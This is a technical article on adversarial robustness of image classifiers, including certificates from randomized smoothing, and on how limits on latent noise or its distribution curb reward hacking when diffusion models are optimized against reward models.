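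The same five researchers measured this problem, which they call excessive invariance, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training images for the closest digit of a different class, after trying small rotations, shifts and other adjustments. It then changed the test digit toward that digit as far as the cap allowed. One version capped how much each pixel could change. Another allowed changes of any size but kept only those in the clusters of pixels that mattered, about 26 pixels out of 784 on average.

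Forty people each labeled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. They then checked how often various classifiers gave the label that people now gave. Binary-ABS in the table is a classifier designed to resist adversarial changes:

| Permitted change | Digits that people relabeled | Ordinary network agrees with people | Binary-ABS agrees with people |
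|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 47% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% |

The last two columns include only relabeled digits, so they are based on a few dozen images at most. Still, every defended model did worse than the ordinary network on all three kinds of change. By the usual test, Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% at a cap of 0.4, meaning it keeps the original label on 60% of the digits under attack. That label counts as correct even when the altered picture shows a different digit.

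A smaller cap reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against larger and larger changes, and the networks agreed with people less as the cap rose. Even those trained with caps below 0.1 agreed with people less than an ordinary network did. Some of the features these networks learn are stable but irrelevant to which digit an image shows. The number of bright pixels, for instance, doesn't make a digit an 8, but it is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST and survives large changes to each pixel.

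No radius rules out both kinds of error unless the distance matches human judgment. Suppose the nearest picture that shows something different from x is at distance 5, while another picture at distance 8 still shows the same thing. A classifier that keeps the correct label for x only up to distance 4 may mislabel the second picture, but one that keeps it up to distance 8 must mislabel the first. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance without such conflicts is as hard as the classification task itself, because a program could use that distance to classify any picture by its nearest labeled neighbor.

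The same conflict occurs with photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues show two alterations of an ImageNet photograph of a tennis ball. One has an ℓ2 length of 24.3 and is nearly invisible. The other is shorter, at 23.2, but replaces the ball with a strawberry. Both lengths are far above the limits commonly used, so the example shows a flaw in ℓ2 distance but doesn't show that the flaw affects current benchmarks.

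More direct evidence comes from CIFAR-10 at the standard cap of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that withstood attack on 73.71% of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labeled the altered versions of the other 2,629 images. The team judged 727 of them invalid because the original label no longer fitted what the raters saw. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters gave the same label as the classifier. The benchmark counts the classifier's answers on these images as errors, even though the attack had changed what the images appeared to show.

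Without the invalid images, the classifier's score rises to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the full set at about 90%, assuming that people would correctly label every image the classifier did. This is close to the plateau they predict for ever larger networks. Three raters from the research team are weak evidence for the exact figure, but each scored at least 21 points higher on the unaltered versions of the same images, so the alterations clearly affected what they saw.

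### Changes outside the cap that people barely notice

Small rotations and shifts show the opposite failure most clearly. If a white vertical stroke on a black background moves sideways by one pixel, the values along one edge go from 0 to 1 and those along the other go from 1 to 0. For a stroke 20 pixels tall, that is 40 changes of the largest possible size, with an ℓ2 length of 6.3, yet a person would hardly notice the shift. Rotating a 224 × 224 photograph by one degree has a similar effect, because it moves a point at the middle of an edge by about two pixels.

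Enlarging the ℓ∞ cap can't solve this, because a cap that permits the shifted stroke has to be 1, which permits every possible picture. Designers therefore have to list changes like this shift separately. Jacobsen and colleagues assumed that digits keep their labels when they rotate by up to 20 degrees or move by up to 6 of 28 pixels, and discarded the cases in which people disagreed. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits with small rotations and shifts as well as capped changes to each pixel. These networks agreed with people more often than networks trained on the capped changes alone, but less often than an ordinary network.

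### Penalizing changes in the prediction

Training can also limit the outcome directly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting a classifier's robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right even though a permitted change would flip the answer. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each. It minimizes the average of

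L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the list of class probabilities for the picture x, y is the correct label, L is the cross-entropy loss, and the maximum is over all pictures x′ within the cap around x. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the second term as the largest KL divergence between the probabilities for the clean and altered pictures. The two forms lead to the same search for x′, because cross-entropy exceeds KL by an amount that depends only on f(x).

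Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean picture and 40% on the worst altered picture. The first term of the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. The KL divergence from the clean prediction to the altered one is 0.55, so with 1/λ = 6 the second term is 3.3, and the change in the prediction accounts for nearly all of the loss. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so training can also include unlabeled pictures.

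At each step, the training program searches for x′ by following the gradient of the second term, moving back inside the cap whenever a move goes outside it. The search starts from a slightly randomized copy of x because the gradient at x is zero. After ten moves, the program updates the network's weights. The search may miss the worst x′, so a low penalty during training does not guarantee a low penalty on pictures it did not find.

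Increasing the weight 1/λ makes a network more stable but less accurate on clean pictures. Raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 27% to 51% and lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 91% to 82%. A larger network trained with TRADES reached 56.6% under attack and 84.9% on clean pictures, compared with 47.0% and 87.3% for an earlier network trained with standard adversarial training.

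TRADES penalizes changes in the network's output, but only between pictures whose distance from each other is within a cap. It does not penalize a changed answer after a small rotation that exceeds the cap. If a change within the cap turns a 3 into a 5, it penalizes the network for correctly changing its answer from 3 to 5.

Robust accuracy has risen considerably since then. In July 2026, Bunzel, in *VanillaBench* (2026), compared 186 defended classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each one with the same four attacks. These are the leaders under the standard ℓ∞ caps:

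| Benchmark | Cap | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The defended models were also less accurate on clean pictures than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 points depending on the benchmark. The accuracy figures measured under attack are upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them.

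### Randomized smoothing

A *certificate* is a proof that no permitted change alters a classifier's answer for a particular picture. Randomized smoothing provides a certificate for any classifier f, however large its gain, by replacing f with a smoothed version g. To classify a picture x, g makes many copies of it, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the class that f chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the exact radius within which g's answer cannot change.

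Take two classes, and suppose that f answers "cat" for a fraction p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. Someone now moves x by a change of length d. Let t be the position of a noisy copy along the direction of that change, measured from x. Before the move, t has mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Afterwards its mean is d, and nothing else about the noise is different. A copy at position t has become more or less likely by the factor

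exp[(td − d²/2)/σ²]

which is smallest where t is lowest. The share of "cat" answers therefore falls furthest if f answers "cat" exactly when t is below some cutoff. For the original share to be p, the cutoff must be σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the move, the share in this worst case is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

and it stays above one half as long as d is less than

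R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. A change of length 0.4 cannot lower the share of "cat" answers from 90% to below 68%. With more than two classes, R is (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)], where p_A and p_B are the shares of the most common class and the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these shares alone.

The proof assumes nothing about f because smoothing replaces the distance between two pictures with the divergence between two distributions of noisy pictures. By the Gaussian formula from the previous section, the KL divergence between these distributions is d²/(2σ²), or 0.32 nats for the change of length 0.4. Running the noisy pictures through f cannot increase this divergence, for the same reason that Eyring and colleagues' image distributions were never farther apart than the noise distributions that produced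 them.

In practice, a program has to estimate p by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the class and another 100,000 to find a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, so a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the pictures harder to classify:

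| Radius | Accuracy on ImageNet without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A radius of 0.5 is small for pictures of this size. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, each value can change by a third of 1/255. The change of 1/255 to every value in the linear example has a length of 1.5, and the 4/255 cap allows lengths up to 6.1.

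*CalCErt* (2026) describes smoothing as still the most common way to get a certificate, alongside networks with controlled Lipschitz constants. Certified accuracy has improved, though less than accuracy under attack. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, with a clean accuracy of 72.3%. Several of the strongest methods first use a diffusion model, which is slow. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) produces certificates in between a ninth and a twelfth of the time, but its certified accuracy on ImageNet does not match that of the diffusion-based methods.

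Certificates for changes to each pixel remain much weaker than test results suggest they could be. On CIFAR-10, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) certifies 65.08% of images when each pixel may change by at most 2/255, but only 35.84% when the cap is 8/255. SortNet, an older method, certifies 40.39% at the larger cap, where the leaderboard's best model scores 75.28% under attack. The gap shows how much accuracy a designer currently gives up to have a proof, but not how much a better proof would gain, because the models are different.

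### What a certificate covers

A smoothing certificate applies to one picture, one radius and the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f. It has a small chance of being wrong, 0.1% in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. When g makes a prediction from only 100 noisy copies, it may return no answer if the vote is close, as it did for 12% of ImageNet pictures. A change just short of the certified radius can make the vote close without altering the winner, so even a certified picture may get no answer.

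The certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same, which is a mistake when the change to the input alters the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier proven to keep the correct original label on at least 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that their program altered within this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 88% of those. The classifier agreed with people on just 12%. The proof was mathematically correct, but the assumption that a change of 0.4 never turns one digit into another was false.

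Other kinds of change need their own certificates. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) covers attacks that may replace everything inside a small patch, which any useful per-pixel cap would rule out. It certifies 69.6% of ImageNet pictures for patches covering 1% of the image and 64.0% for patches covering 3%, counting an answer as correct if the true class is among the five most likely. These proofs do not cover a faint change spread across the whole picture.

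A classifier's top class can stay the same while its probabilities change. Its confidence that a scan shows a tumor could drop from 95% to 55% after a permitted change, and the prediction would still count as certified, although a doctor might treat the two results very differently. *CalCErt* proposes certificates for whether a medical classifier's confidence remains reliable under attack, and describes this as an unexplored problem in medical imaging.

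## Limits on the latent noise behind a single image

Noise optimization adjusts the latent noise behind a single image while the generator's weights stay frozen. The noise is the control variable, and the outcome is the image, which a reward model scores. The method resembles an adversarial attack on a classifier, since both follow a gradient to find a change in the network's input that moves its output in a chosen direction.

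### From noise to picture and back

To train a diffusion model, engineers mix pictures with random noise and teach a network to predict the noise in the mixture. The mixture at step t is

x_t = √a_t × picture + √(1 − a_t) × noise

where a_t rises from almost 0 at the noisiest step, T, to 1 at step 0. Stable Diffusion v1.5 (SDv1.5), the generator in most of the experiments below, works on a compressed picture of 16,384 numbers, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

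Generation runs the process in reverse, starting from pure noise x_T. At each step, the network predicts the noise ε in x_t. Subtracting it gives a guess at the finished picture,

x̂ = [x_t − √(1 − a_t) ε]/√a_t

and the program mixes this guess with slightly less noise than before:

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} x̂ + √(1 − a_{t−1} − σ_t²) ε + σ_t z_t

Here z_t is fresh random noise and σ_t controls how much of it is added at step t. If every σ_t is zero, the starting noise alone determines the picture. Otherwise the picture also depends on the noise added along the way.

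Either way, someone who fixes all the noise also fixes the picture, so the whole process is a function x = M(z), where z stands for all the noise vectors together. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the reward r with respect to the noise:

∇_z r(M(z)) = J(z)ᵀ ∇r(x)

where J(z) is the matrix of derivatives of the picture with respect to the noise. The program finds which changes to the finished picture would raise the score, then works back through every denoising step to find the changes to the noise that would produce them.

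Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), the method of Tang and colleagues, adjusts the starting noise and the noise at every step. With 50 steps, it adjusts about 836,000 numbers for one picture. This finer control raises the reward faster than adjusting the starting noise alone. In about five minutes per picture, DNO raised SDv1.5's average Aesthetic Score from 5.367 to 8.587. Generating ordinary pictures for ten minutes and keeping the best one reached 6.531.

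### DNO's test for ordinary noise

When Tang and colleagues asked for a "black duck" and rewarded brightness, 50 steps of optimization turned the duck white. They attribute such failures to the noise. A vector of 16,384 independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 1, almost always has a length within 2 or 3 of 128. The all-zero vector has the highest probability density, but a random draw almost never comes near it. The network has learned only from ordinary noise and can make large errors on anything else. SDv1.5 produced a picture with nothing recognizable in it from all zeros, and a poor picture from one block of numbers repeated four times.

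DNO therefore tests whether the noise still looks like a random draw. The program shuffles the numbers, splits them into m pairs and makes two measurements. M₁ is the length of the average pair, which should be close to zero. M₂ is the distance between the identity matrix and the average of each pair multiplied by its own transpose. It should also be close to zero, because each number has variance 1 and no correlation with its partner. Standard inequalities limit the probability of large deviations, and for the average pair the limit is

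p₁ = 2 exp(−mM₁²/4)

A similar formula gives p₂ for M₂. Suppose optimization raises all 16,384 numbers by 0.05. No single number looks unusual, but M₁ is about 0.07 and p₁ is about 0.00007. The all-zero vector has exactly the expected average but fails the test on M₂, with a p₂ of about 10⁻²⁸².

The optimizer then maximizes

r(M(z)) + γ × E[ln p₁ + ln p₂]

where the average is over random shuffles and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At a γ of 0.1, the value for the Aesthetic Score, the shift of 0.05 costs about one point of reward and the all-zero vector costs about 65.

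This limit does not restrict how far the noise can move from a starting point. Reversing the sign of every number leaves both measurements unchanged, although it moves the noise by 256, twice its own length. Shuffling also means that the penalty, averaged over all shuffles, depends only on which values the noise contains, not on where they are. Sorting an ordinary draw to put its largest values at the top of the picture would therefore leave the penalty the same, even though such an arrangement would practically never arise by chance.

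Tang and colleagues tested the penalty with 1,000 random seeds. They rewarded brightness for black animals and darkness for white ones, so that the reward contradicted the prompt. With the penalty, the reward rose a little more slowly, but the pictures matched their prompts better throughout. When they optimized the Aesthetic Score, the penalty barely affected how fast it rose and kept two other preference scores from falling.

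Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, tested DNO independently, using its published code and settings. They optimized PickScore, a model of which pictures people prefer, and checked three other scores:

| | PickScore (optimized) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDv1.5 | 0.218 | 0.279 | 0.339 | 5.232 |
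| DNO | 0.289 | 0.290 | 0.396 | 5.075 |

Two of the other scores rose slightly and one fell, so some of the improvement probably carried over to qualities that DNO was not optimizing. But all of these scores are proxies and may miss the same flaws.

### MIRA's results

Zhai and colleagues consider limits on the noise insufficient and penalize drift in the pictures instead. Their method, MIRA, is meant to maximize

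r(x) − β KL(p(x|z)‖p(x|z₀))

where p(x|z) is the distribution of pictures from the adjusted noise z, and z₀ is the original noise.

They compared MIRA with DNO, including its penalty, on 45 prompts that each named an animal. Both methods took 50 optimization steps and about five minutes per picture. CLIPScore estimates how well a picture matches its prompt, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the method's picture to one from the unmodified generator:

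| Method | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | Preferred to SDv1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDv1.5 | 5.367 | – | – |
| MIRA | 5.646 | 25.964 | 60.0% |
| Best of 50 ordinary pictures | 6.111 | 24.070 | 55.6% |
| DNO | 9.044 | 22.959 | 42.2% |

They also measured drift with CMMD, a distance between two collections of pictures, using 900 pictures from SDv1.5 as the reference. The distance was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. MIRA's penalty does not use CMMD, so this is a fair check that MIRA's pictures stayed closer to ordinary ones.

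But MIRA also optimized much less. DNO raised the Aesthetic Score by 3.68 points and MIRA raised it by 0.28, less than a tenth as much. An optimizer that did nothing would have drifted less than either. Choosing the best of 50 ordinary pictures raised the score more than twice as much as MIRA did, in about a third of the time, although its CLIPScore was lower. (A second table lists best-of-50 at 6.044 instead of 6.111, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

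A fairer test would stop DNO once it reached MIRA's score. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, DNO reached 5.754 after one minute, slightly above MIRA's final score. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early would improve CLIPScores and lower rewards, but they don't compare the two methods at the same reward.

The brightness and darkness rewards come closer to such a comparison. MIRA achieved 87% of DNO's gain in brightness and 84% of its gain in darkness. GPT-4o still preferred MIRA's pictures in 78% of the brightness comparisons and 64% of the darkness comparisons. In one example, DNO's picture was almost completely black and no longer showed the white cat from the prompt. Best-of-50 helped little because ordinary pictures are rarely so bright or dark. Its average brightness was 0.105, compared with 0.805 for MIRA.

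GPT-4o's instructions may have favored MIRA somewhat. They told it to prefer pictures without overly vivid colors, heavy sharpening or unnatural light, which are common side effects of optimizing a reward. Zhai and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers which picture they would rather receive for a given prompt, counting a lack of preference as half a vote for each method:

| Generator | Reward | Comparison | Preference for MIRA |
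|---|---|---|---|
| SDv1.5 | Aesthetic Score | DNO | 80.30% |
| SDXL | HPSv2 | DNO | 55.75% |
| SDXL-Turbo | HPSv2 | ReNO | 63.35% |

MIRA's large advantage over DNO nearly disappeared on SDXL, a larger generator. The prompts and the reward also changed, so it is unclear which of the three changes caused this. A stronger generator may be harder to push into producing bad pictures, or HPSv2 may be harder to exploit than the Aesthetic Score.

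MIRA also had no clear advantage over some methods that don't adjust noise by gradient. With equal computing time and the Aesthetic Score as the reward, GPT-4o chose MIRA in 53% of comparisons with best-of-50 and 38% of comparisons with DAS, which generates several pictures in parallel and favors the more promising ones as it goes.

### What the proof about nearby noise establishes

The theoretical case for MIRA rests on a proposition that closeness in noise does not imply closeness in the resulting picture distributions. Zhai and colleagues prove it with a chain of single numbers that starts at z and follows

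x_{t−1} = θx_t + ε_t

for T steps, where each ε_t is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and θ is greater than 1. The end of the chain is Gaussian with mean θᵀz, where the superscript is the number of steps, and a variance that does not depend on z. The KL divergence between the results of two starting values is therefore

KL = C(z₁ − z₂)², with C = θ²ᵀ(θ² − 1)/[2σ²(θ²ᵀ − 1)]

With θ = 1.1, σ = 1 and 50 steps, C is 0.105, and starting values 0.01 apart lead to a divergence of 0.00001 nats. Running the chain longer hardly changes C, because the chain amplifies the fresh noise along with the original difference. With θ = 1,000, C is about 500,000, and the same starting difference leads to a divergence of 50 nats.

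The proof thus shows that no single constant works for every possible model. But anyone generating pictures uses one particular model, with one value of θ. For that model, the divergence falls to zero as the two starting values approach each other, so limiting the control variable also limits the outcome.

A similar bound holds for a real diffusion model if only the starting noise differs and all later noise is fresh. The first denoising step produces a Gaussian whose mean μ depends on the starting noise and whose standard deviation is σ. As in randomized smoothing, the later steps cannot increase the divergence. Hence

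KL(p(x|z)‖p(x|z₀)) ≤ ‖μ(z) − μ(z₀)‖²/(2σ²)

If the two means are 0.1 apart and σ is 0.3 (invented values), the KL is at most 0.056 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any kind of picture can then rise by at most 17 percentage points.

This bound doesn't cover the experiments, because DNO and MIRA both adjust all the noise. Each choice of noise then gives exactly one picture. The KL divergence between two such one-picture distributions is infinite if the pictures differ in even one pixel, so it is the same for a slight improvement as for a missing fly. The gain from noise to picture matters instead. The example pictures of Zhai and colleagues are good evidence that this gain can be large, but they don't show that it is unlimited. Tang and colleagues assume the opposite, that the reward varies smoothly with the noise, to prove that small enough gradient steps raise the average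 reward.

Another problem is that the proposition concerns noise vectors that are close together, while DNO's penalty allows the noise to move any distance as long as it looks like a random draw. So even a proof that every generator has unlimited gain would not show whether DNO's penalty works.

### What MIRA's penalty measures

MIRA's estimate of the KL divergence comes from the network's scores. The *score* s at a given step is the direction in which the current, partly denoised picture would become more probable. The program generates a picture from the original noise and adds up

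S₀ = Σ σ_t²‖s(x_t)‖²

over all the steps. It computes the same sum, S, for each picture it makes from adjusted noise, and uses β(S₀ − S) as the penalty.

This difference compares the total lengths of two sets of vectors and ignores their directions. It is zero whenever the totals are equal, even if one picture shows a fly and the other an empty background. If S₀ is 1,000 and S is 1,010, the difference is −10 and the penalty becomes a bonus. Neither could happen with a true KL divergence. Zhai and colleagues found slightly negative values when they measured drift this way and attribute them to the small number of samples, but the formula allows negative values with any number of samples.

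The original picture has even less influence on the optimization than the formula suggests. The program computes S₀ once, before the first adjustment, so S₀ is a constant and the gradient of β(S₀ − S) is the gradient of −βS. Every step pushes S upward, even when it already exceeds S₀, and never pulls the new picture toward the original.

The derivation of MIRA's penalty equates the score at each step with the gap between x_t and its predicted mean, divided by σ_t². In this sampler, that gap is the injected noise multiplied by σ_t, so each term in the sum reduces to the squared length of one noise vector. Read this way, the penalty is itself a limit on noise. If a program instead calculates the score from the network's noise predictions, the terms measure the lengths of those predictions, which depend on the emerging picture but still don't measure its distance from the original.

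The per-step penalty of Kim and colleagues shows what a comparison of this kind needs. They leave the noise alone and adjust the null-text embedding, the numerical code for an empty prompt, which the generator uses as a baseline when it follows the real prompt. Changing this code changes the network's prediction for the same partly denoised picture. The KL divergence at each step is then a positive constant times

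‖ε(x_t, φ′) − ε(x_t, φ)‖²

where φ and φ′ are the old and new codes. This is never negative, and it is zero only when the two predictions are identical. The same approach would not work for MIRA, because its network and prompt never change. At the same point x_t, the two predictions would always be equal.

With this penalty and another on the change to the code itself, the method raised PickScore to 0.315, compared with 0.289 for DNO, and also scored higher than DNO on the other three measures. Part of the gain may come from a separate search, since the method also generates several candidates at each denoising step and keeps the best.

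None of this contradicts MIRA's measured results. Its pictures did match their prompts better than DNO's, and the CMMD figures don't depend on the questionable formula. But the experiments can't show that limiting the distribution of pictures was the reason, because the penalty doesn't measure a distance between pictures or their distributions.

### Stricter tests of the noise

Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) found in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* that improving the limits on noise made a considerable difference. This would be unlikely if such limits were insufficient in principle.

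They begin with what the existing penalties overlook. ReNO's penalty considers only the length of the noise vector. For a vector of D numbers it equals, up to a constant,

‖z‖²/2 − (D − 1) ln‖z‖

which is smallest when ‖z‖² = D − 1. A vector in which every number is 1 has a squared length of D, so it passes almost perfectly despite containing no randomness at all.

Hwang and colleagues combine two kinds of test. One requires the average and the average square of the noise values to match those of a standard Gaussian. The other uses a Fourier transform to check the strength of the noise at different frequencies. Random noise has about the same average strength at every frequency, while a regular pattern concentrates its strength at a few. They check frequencies in groups of 16, because forcing each one to the average would remove the natural variation between them.

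One test applied each penalty to noise that started as a checkerboard. Penalties on length and similar overall statistics left a strong checkerboard after 10,000 steps. DNO's penalty weakened the pattern but left visible structure in the noise and unnatural textures in the picture. The new penalty produced ordinary-looking noise and a clean picture in about a fiftieth of the time DNO's penalty took.

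Hwang and colleagues then optimized the Aesthetic Score with a one-step version of FLUX, another image generator. Without a penalty, two preference scores that were not being optimized fell steadily and the pictures became cartoon-like. With the new penalty, those two scores and the Aesthetic Score were higher at every stage than with DNO's or ReNO's penalty. The method therefore didn't avoid hacking merely by optimizing less, which is the main doubt about MIRA's comparison with DNO. However, they used other reward models to judge the pictures, and they did not test MIRA or any other limit on the pictures themselves.

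They apply their penalty to shuffled noise too, so it has the same blind spot. In the checkerboard test, optimization still broke up the pattern, but they caution that a low penalty doesn't guarantee that the noise is Gaussian.

Small, precisely aimed changes are harder still to catch. Moving a vector of 16,384 numbers by a distance of 1 in a direction unrelated to it typically changes its squared length by about 2. Ordinary draws differ from each other in squared length by about 180, so a test of length could not detect the change. If the generator's gain in that direction is large, the picture could change markedly while the noise still passes. And even a perfect test would have to accept any noise that the generator might ordinarily receive, including the noise behind its occasional pictures without a fly. (Limits on the distribution that an optimizer draws noise from, which the next section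 covers, can at least restrict how often such noise comes up.)

### Artifacts that pass DNO's penalty

Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Evolution Search*, support MIRA's criticism of DNO with a different kind of evidence. They used DNO with its penalty to raise PickScore on SDXL and examined the pictures over 30 steps. In one sequence the score rose from 21.81 to 25.07, while unnatural patterns spread through the fine textures. They conclude that the penalty reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. The evidence is a few picture sequences, with no measurement of the artifacts, and it comes from a group proposing a rival method. But it agrees with what Hwang and colleagues saw in the checkerboard test.

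Ye and colleagues also measured how the gain from noise to picture varies with the direction of the change in the noise. They added changes of length 1 to SDXL's starting noise in eight frequency bands, from broad shapes to fine grain, and averaged the results over 100 prompts. The gain fell steadily as the frequency rose.

Their explanation follows one frequency through the denoising process. A disturbance at that frequency shrinks along with the noise until the picture's own content there becomes stronger than the noise. From then on the network treats the disturbance as part of the picture and preserves it. Broad shapes are the strongest part of most pictures, so they emerge early, and disturbances to them have the least time to shrink. If the strength of the picture's content falls with frequency ω as ω^(−b), measured as power, the predicted gain is proportional to

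ω^(−b/2)

For SDXL's compressed pictures, b is about 1.29, so a frequency eight times as high has about a quarter of the gain. This calculation assumes small disturbances that don't mix frequencies, which is only roughly true of a real network. Still, it means that a fixed radius around the starting noise would permit much larger changes to a picture's layout than to its texture.

DNO's artifacts are in the fine texture, even though Ye and colleagues found the lowest gain there. They measured the gain from noise to picture, whereas an optimizer follows the gain from noise to reward. They argue that reward models are unusually sensitive to fine patterns, which can make up for the small change in the picture. DNO also adjusts the noise that enters late in the process, which has fewer steps in which to shrink, and the measurements cover only the starting noise.

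Spectral Evolution Search limits which parts of the noise the optimizer may change. It freezes the high frequencies and searches only the lowest, which leaves one number to adjust for every 256 in the original noise. It draws a batch of candidates, keeps those whose images score highest, and draws the next batch from a Gaussian fitted to those it kept. It needs no gradients, so it also works with rewards that return only a number.

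With a budget of 200 pictures per prompt, searching only low frequencies raised SDXL's Aesthetic Score from 5.22 to 6.55, compared with 6.35 for keeping the best of 200 ordinary pictures. In a separate test, searching all frequencies reached only 5.96 and searching a random set of directions of the same size reached 5.66, so the improvement came from the choice of low frequencies. The low-frequency search also generally beat the competing methods on scores it didn't optimize.

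Ye and colleagues overstate the effect of freezing the noise's high frequencies when they say it physically rules out high-frequency artifacts. The network is nonlinear, so changing the low frequencies of the noise can also alter fine detail in the image, and the method doesn't limit how far the low frequencies can move. They left DNO out of their main comparison because they considered its image quality too unstable, so their results don't show how the two limits on noise compare at the same reward.

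## Limits on the distribution of latent noise

Limiting the distribution that noise is drawn from can limit how often an optimizer picks noise that leads to a bad picture, which testing a single noise vector can't do. The control variable is now the noise distribution, and the outcome is the distribution of images or robot actions that a frozen generator makes from it. A limit on the KL divergence of the noise distribution also bounds the KL divergence of the output distribution, however large the generator's gain.

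### Why a generator cannot increase KL

Let p₀ be the ordinary Gaussian noise distribution and p the new one. The generator turns a noise vector z into an output x, which gives the output distributions P₀ and P. The *data-processing inequality* states that

KL(P‖P₀) ≤ KL(p‖p₀)

The proof applies the chain rule for KL to the pair (z, x) in both orders. Taking the noise first, the KL of the pair is KL(p‖p₀) plus the average KL between the two distributions of x given z. That second part is zero, because the same generator treats the same z in the same way in both cases. Taking the output first, the KL of the pair is KL(P‖P₀) plus the average KL between the two distributions of z given x. Both totals describe the same pair, so

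KL(p‖p₀) = KL(P‖P₀) + average KL(p(z|x)‖p₀(z|x))

The last term is never negative, which proves the inequality. It measures how far the optimizer has shifted probability among noise vectors that give the same picture, which does not affect the outputs.

Suppose a program adds the same vector of length 1 to every draw of Gaussian noise. The noise KL is 1²/2 = 0.5 nats, so the KL of the pictures is at most 0.5 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits their TV to 0.5. The exact TV between the two noise distributions is 0.38, and the generator can't increase it, so the TV of the pictures is also at most 0.38. If the base generator leaves the fly out of 10% of its pictures, the shift can raise this share to at most 39%, by the formula from randomized smoothing.

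The result is very different if an optimizer may move each vector by up to 1 in a direction chosen for that vector. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least 39% of all draws lie within a distance of 1 from some vector that gives a picture without the fly. Individually chosen moves can therefore give a picture without the fly for at least 39% of draws, which is the most that a fixed shift can achieve. With a high-gain generator, individually chosen moves could remove the fly from every picture.

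Checking the chosen vectors one at a time wouldn't reveal a change in their distribution. A program that always returned the same ordinary draw would pass any test of a single vector, but it would only ever produce one picture, and its KL divergence would be infinite. Choosing the best of 50 randomly drawn pictures is a milder case. A kind of picture that makes up 1% of the draws can make up about 40% of the winners.

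### Aiming for a distribution one vector at a time

*Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents ZeNO, a method that tries to get the right distribution from a search that moves individual vectors. ZeNO makes 16 slightly different copies of the current noise, scores the resulting pictures, and moves toward the copies that scored above average. It then adds a little fresh noise and rescales the vector to the typical length of a random draw. In the image experiments, it repeats these steps 200 times per picture.

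With small steps and exact estimates, ZeNO's updates provably draw noise from the Gaussian distribution reweighted by an exponential of a smoothed reward. A two-dimensional test with three clusters agreed well with this result. The target shares were 13.9%, 67.3% and 18.8%, and ZeNO's were 14.0%, 70.0% and 16.0%.

The image experiments offer no comparable assurance. With the published step sizes, the updates target a distribution that weights images by roughly exp(30r), so one extra point of reward multiplies an image's probability relative to the base by about 10¹³. The researchers also report the highest-scoring noise found during the search, which is not a random draw from the target distribution. Resetting the length of the noise vectors doesn't bound the KL divergence, because vectors of the right length can still all point the same way.

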